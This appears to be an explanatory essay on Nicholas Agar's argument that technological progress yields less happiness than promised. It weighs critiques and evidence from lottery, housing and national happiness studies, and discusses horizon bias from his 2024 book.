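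Agar discusses the marginal contributions of technologies to well-being. A marginal contribution is what the next unit adds, regardless of how much earlier units added. Mobile phones may have improved billions of lives, but the next model may add almost nothing. A government that wants the most well-being for its money should keep moving funds from one use to another as long as the next pound does more good in the new use. In an interview with Founding Fuel, Agar agreed that it was useful to think of the marginal value of technology as falling, as the interviewer had suggested. Anderson reports that Agar finds diminishing returns in happiness from technology and unforeseen opportunity costs, which are the benefits people give up by spending on one thing instead of another.

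The chapter compares mobile phones with cancer therapies, and Agar is sceptical about both. His website, nicholasagar.com, mentions cures for cancer alongside holiday resorts on Mars as advances from which people expect too much collective happiness. But delaying a therapy does much more harm than delaying a phone. People who wait ten extra years for a better phone miss some fun, and their children will find it ordinary anyway, whereas a ten-year delay to a therapy that would save 10,000 lives a year results in 100,000 preventable deaths.

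Agar also stresses the importance of subjectively positive technological progress, which people experience as an improvement. The timing of inventions might matter for this. Suppose, with the same illustrative numbers, that three inventions all arrive in the first of three equally large generations. That generation gains 3.0 points and the next two gain 0.6 each, for a total of 4.2. If one invention arrives in each generation instead, the gains are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, for a total of 3.6. The slower pace produces less happiness overall but spreads it much more evenly, and every generation experiences an improvement of its own.

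In his later work, Agar warns about research spending more than he recommends amounts. Agar and Whatley quote the Harvard researcher David Sinclair's claim that it's "actually going to be easy to cure aging and cancer", and they advise against betting everything on such breakthroughs. Agar and colleagues say that 50 years of chemotherapy have barely reduced overall cancer mortality. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer has in fact fallen by about a third since 1991, but less smoking and earlier detection explain much of the fall. Agar still thinks medical advances are good to pursue, and he told Founding Fuel that he would love to see a better treatment for malaria.

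Agar is less clear about how closely governments should direct the work. In 2020 he told Project Syndicate that refocusing innovation to control for a specific future scenario was "a recipe for disappointment". In 2024 he told the same publication that the Moon landing succeeded because its planners had worked it out "to the last boring detail", and he contrasted it with enticing visions such as a wholesale cure for cancer. The two remarks are compatible if he means that governments should pay for steps that researchers can already describe, such as a trial of a particular drug, and be wary of anyone who promises a cure by a certain date.

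## What critics reply and what happiness data show

*The Sceptical Optimist* has received little published response. Anderson's short review for Library Journal recommended it to readers of philosophy, sociology and ethics. Network Review, the journal of the Scientific and Medical Network, called it "a refreshing corrective to the excesses of technological optimism", according to a bookseller's page. No long review seems to have appeared in an academic journal, but philosophers have discussed Agar's argument. John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* classifies the argument and offers two replies to it.

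### The treadmill critique

Danaher counts people as techno-optimists if they believe that good outweighs bad, or will, largely because of technology. He thinks a defence of this view needs four premises. The optimist has to state the present or future facts, choose the values by which to judge them, show that the good prevails by those values, and show that technology is an important part of the reason.

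He classifies Agar's argument as a treadmill critique, his term for the objection that improvements do not leave us better off because our standards rise with them. He traces the idea to Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century pessimist, who thought that people who satisfy one desire immediately move on to another. Such a critic can accept every fact the optimist mentions and still dispute the choice of values and the verdict that the good prevails, because a standard that rises as fast as conditions improve may never be met.

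In Danaher's version of the critique, people adapt to new technology and become dissatisfied with it, which leaves no grounds for expecting the good to prevail in the long run. This is a stronger claim than most of what Agar wrote, since Agar's weak claim is only that people overstate the gains. Danaher also treats adaptation and normalization as much the same thing. The critique as he states it has a gap. If a woman's satisfaction with life rises from 7 to 8 and then falls back to 7, she has gained nothing lasting, but the good may still prevail in her life, as it did before. Adaptation is a much bigger problem for the radical optimists, because they promise large improvements.

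Danaher first replies that many values aren't on a treadmill. Longer lives, less absolute poverty, fewer life-threatening illnesses and more equal opportunities are good even if people get used to them. He says that someone who lives to 150 is better off, all things considered, than someone who dies at 70, even if each extra year adds less than the one before. According to Danaher, Agar concedes that subjective satisfaction and subjective well-being may be the only values the critique affects.

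The concession does little damage to Agar's argument, because his target was always the promise of happiness. He can say that an optimist who appeals to longevity instead has given up the disputed claim. But longevity complicates his argument even if only happiness counts. If we add up yearly satisfaction scores, a person who averages 6.5 accumulates 455 points over 70 years and 975 over 150. Normalization may hold the average at 6.5, but the person still gains 80 years at that level. Agar compares societies by their average happiness, which leaves out this gain.

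The other reply comes from David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. If people always drift back to a baseline, technology might raise that baseline. Danaher thinks this would be worth doing even if people adapted to it, because a world where everyone has a higher baseline contains more good. Normalization doesn't seem to undermine this proposal, since a child born with a baseline of 8 instead of 6 would feel better even if that feeling seemed ordinary to them.

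Agar could answer that hardly any of the optimists' promises are of this kind. Clean water and miniature factories change people's surroundings, not their baselines. He could also doubt that anyone can raise a baseline safely. Levy (2012), in *Ecological Engineering*, argues that reshaping people's environments is likely to work better than altering their minds with drugs or genes, because human limitations often come from dispositions that are also useful and the available enhancements have significant drawbacks. Pearce's proposal therefore shows that the treadmill isn't inevitable, but it doesn't support the claim that ordinary inventions will make people much happier.

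### Lottery winners and accident victims

In 1978 the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published the study that made hedonic adaptation famous. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 22 people from the same areas who hadn't won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The winners also got less pleasure from ordinary things such as talking with a friend. The accident victims averaged 2.96, clearly lower than the comparison group, though popular accounts often say that both they and the winners returned to normal.

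The study provides little evidence about the winners either. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between samples of 22 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points. The true effect of winning could then have been anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.8. The researchers also had no ratings from before the win.

Later studies that followed the same people over time found more lasting effects. *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) reviews the evidence and cites two British studies, Gardner and Oswald (2007) and Apouey and Clark (2015), that document continuing gains among lottery winners. Gardner and Oswald found that the mental health of people who won between £1,000 and £120,000 had improved by 1.4 points on a 36-point scale two years later. But the review also cites a German study in which people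 adapted completely to changes in income within four years.

The evidence on disability has changed in a similar way. Levy writes that early enthusiasm exaggerated how much people adapt, and that the strongest form of set-point theory, the view that life events can't change a person's fixed level of happiness, is untenable. But adaptation can still be remarkable. He describes a study of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost totally paralysed and can at most blink. Each participant rated their previous two weeks on a personal scale from −5, the worst time of their life, to +5, the best. The patients averaged about +2, as healthy people did, though the patients' answers varied much more. Levy concludes that life events often matter far less than people predict, which fits Agar's weak claim well.

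A lottery winner becomes richer than her neighbours, but a technology that spreads to everyone gives nobody an advantage over others. If part of a winner's lasting gain in well-being comes from being richer than her neighbours, the lottery studies overstate the benefit of a widely shared invention.

### Better houses for poor families

Housing is closer to the technologies that optimists promise to the poor. The charity TECHO builds simple prefabricated houses for families in Latin American slums, many of whom live in homes with dirt floors and walls of cardboard, tin or plastic. Each new house has a raised floor of 18 square metres, but no kitchen, bathroom or running water. It costs less than $1,000, and the family pays a tenth of that.

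TECHO couldn't build for everyone, so it chose families by lottery, which Galiani and colleagues used as an experiment. They studied 2,373 eligible households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. TECHO offered a house to 57% of them, and more than 85% of those families accepted. Some settlements got their houses earlier than others, so by the follow-up interviews, an average of 24 months had passed since the offer in some settlements and 16 months in others. The researchers compared families with and without the offer in each settlement, then tested whether the effect was smaller where the houses were older.

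At the start, about 27% of families were satisfied with their quality of life. After 16 months, the offer of a house had raised that share by 26 percentage points. After 24 months the effect was only about 10 points, so roughly 60% of the gain had gone. These figures leave out families with no recorded answer. Many answers were missing because of a data problem in El Salvador, but filling them in changed the result very little. The houses hadn't deteriorated, and the families' incomes hadn't fallen. Richer families within a slum adapted no faster than poorer ones, although one might expect them to if status explained the fading.

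This is strong evidence that people adapt even when an invention meets a basic need, which earlier researchers had doubted. But part of the gain remained after two years, and the researchers estimated that it was equivalent to quadrupling a family's monthly income.

In the journal version of their study, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) forecast that the whole effect would disappear after 28 months. They extrapolated this from a model, and the result depends heavily on the shape of the decline. A straight line through the results at 16 and 24 months reaches zero at about 29 months. If the gain shrinks by the same proportion every month, a quarter of it remains after 28 months, and it never quite reaches zero. Some longer studies have also found lasting benefits. Galiani and colleagues cite Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped families leave very poor neighbourhoods.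 Ten to fifteen years later, people who lived in less poor areas because of it were still substantially happier.

### National happiness over decades

The economist Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974 that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, but that a country's happiness doesn't seem to rise in the long run as its income grows. Researchers call this the Easterlin paradox. It seems to be the kind of evidence Agar needs, because it covers whole societies over periods in which a new generation grows up.

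The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in 2008 with data in which income and happiness rose together. Easterlin and his colleagues replied that this result mixed short periods with long ones. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a study covering only a few years will find a link to income even if there is none over decades.

Bartolini and Sarracino (2014), in *It's not the economy, stupid!*, tested whether the link between income and happiness depends on the length of time studied. For the long run, they used surveys from 27 countries with about 169,000 observations, requiring at least 15 years of data and three rounds of interviews from each country. They left out formerly communist countries because the upheaval around 1989 could have affected happiness for many other reasons. For shorter periods, they used European surveys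 taken every two years. Income growth was associated with rising happiness over two years, less so over six, and not at all in the long run. Membership of clubs and associations, their long-run measure of social ties, predicted long-run happiness much better than income growth did.

Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor later estimated, from surveys in more than 50 countries, that an additional percentage point of annual economic growth would take about a thousand years to raise a country's life satisfaction by one extra point on a ten-point scale.

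But the paradox is about differences in economic growth, and technology crosses borders. A simple version of the test is:

change in happiness = a + b × (growth rate)

The researchers estimate b, which shows whether countries that grow faster gain more happiness. Vaccines and mobile phones reach slow-growing countries too, and any happiness they bring everywhere is part of a, the change common to all countries. If every country gained half a point from the same inventions, b could still be zero. Average happiness has risen in many Western European countries, as Bartolini and Sarracino note, but has fallen slightly in the United States. The Easterlin paradox is therefore good evidence against the idea that growth reliably makes rich societies happier, but much weaker evidence about how inventions such as penicillin affected happiness.

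### Changed feelings and changed scales

All of these studies rely on people's own ratings, which depend on what the numbers mean to each person. Suppose a family rates its life at 5 in a shack, 7 in a new house, and 5 again two years later. The pleasure may have worn off, which would be adaptation. Or the family may feel as good as it did in the first month but have seen better houses since, and now reserve a 7 for something grander. In that case the family has not adapted, and its ratings no longer reflect a gain it still feels.

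Galiani and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Random selection makes it likely that the two groups began with similar ideas of what counts as "satisfied", but it doesn't help if the new house changes those ideas. The study of locked-in patients has a related problem, because its scale runs from the worst to the best time of one's own life and may mean something different to each patient.

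The economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik apply this idea to the Easterlin paradox in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025). They use American surveys that asked people to rate their present lives and their lives some years earlier. If Americans rated their lives at an average of 6.5 in both 1960 and 1965, but in 1965 rated their lives of five years before at only 6.0, the published averages would show no change, even though people using a single scale on a single day reported a gain of half a point. Prati and Senik conclude that people have reinterpreted the scale. After correcting for this, they find that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, broadly in line with income, health and education.

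If they are right, the flat line that makes the paradox striking is partly an illusion. But the correction depends on memory, and the same two economists had earlier found that people tend to understate their past happiness. The missing half point in the example could come from a new scale or from misremembering 1960.

Agar's comparison between happiness and ageing gives him another answer. Only people who were alive in 1960 can say how their lives have changed since then. Adding up their reported gains decade by decade is like adding up the birthdays in a village whose average age never changes. The total could describe an imaginary person who lived through all the improvements, while young people, who never knew the old conditions, kept bringing average happiness back down. So even if people's memories were perfect, their reports would not rule out hedonic normalization.

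Higher standards can also, in a sense, really lower satisfaction. A man who once thought his life excellent and now thinks it mediocre may have changed his opinion of his life, not just his use of the rating scale, even though his moods are the same. Changing standards affect answers about how people felt yesterday less than answers about life as a whole, but people can reinterpret "happy" too.

### From one life to several generations

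The studies of lotteries and houses follow adults who remember their earlier lives. Agar's theory is mainly about later generations, who have no such memory, so adaptation among these adults is only indirect evidence for it. Fast adaptation supports the theory, but lasting gains don't refute it. If a mother stops enjoying a dry floor within two years, her daughter, who has never slept on a wet one, probably won't be thrilled by it either. But if the mother stays happier for life, the daughter may still take the floor for granted.

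Children may even benefit more than their parents. Cattaneo and colleagues found in 2009 that replacing dirt floors with cement in Mexican slums made mothers happier and less depressed. It also greatly reduced parasites and anaemia in young children. A girl who grows up without worms may be a healthier and happier adult, even if she takes cement floors for granted.

A direct test would have to compare people who live in the same conditions now but grew up in different ones. Surveys of old and young people can't do this alone, because age affects happiness in other ways. It would be more useful to compare places that got a technology at different times. If one district had electricity from 1930 and its neighbour from 1950, researchers could compare people born in 1935 in both districts when they were 45. On Agar's account, those who grew up with oil lamps should be slightly happier with electric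 light than those who grew up with it. The researchers would still need to allow for any harm that poor light and smoke did to the oil-lamp group's schooling and health.

### The 2024 book and horizon bias

Agar returned to the subject in *How to Think about Progress*, which he wrote with the journalist Stuart Whatley and the philosopher Dan Weijers. The book keeps his warning about well-being but gives much more attention to whether breakthroughs will come soon. Horizon bias, the habit of expecting breakthroughs too early, disappoints people even before they can get used to an invention.

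Agar and colleagues blame selective memory. Schools teach children that the steam engine led to the internal combustion engine, but not what enthusiasts of each period promised. In the early days of the internet, for example, politicians as different as Al Gore and Newt Gingrich expected a new age of freedom. The book compares the public to gamblers in a casino that offers mystery prizes. A gambler who hopes for a Porsche and wins a steak dinner soon forgets the Porsche and hurries back for the next draw.

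In the earlier theory, normalization explains why people undervalue what they already have. Horizon bias adds an explanation of why repeated disappointments don't make them more careful about the next promise. Agar and colleagues mention a venture capital firm's forecasts of commercial fusion plants in the 2030s, asteroid mining in the 2040s and partly reversible ageing by 2050.

Examples of failed promises can't establish a general bias, though, because a critic can select only the failures. A fair test would collect forecasts before their dates arrived, then count how many proved too optimistic or too pessimistic. Some artificial intelligence capabilities, for example, arrived earlier than many forecasters had predicted. Horizon bias may still be common in cancer research or fusion, where experiments are slow and expensive, but it isn't a safe assumption about every technology.

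The authors' practical advice depends less on the dates. They compare a preference for technological solutions to a police officer's racial bias. The officer will arrest some real criminals, but he will also make wrongful arrests and miss people he should have caught. Similarly, a government that always looks for an invention will sometimes be right, but it will sometimes overlook a change in law or habits that would have worked sooner.
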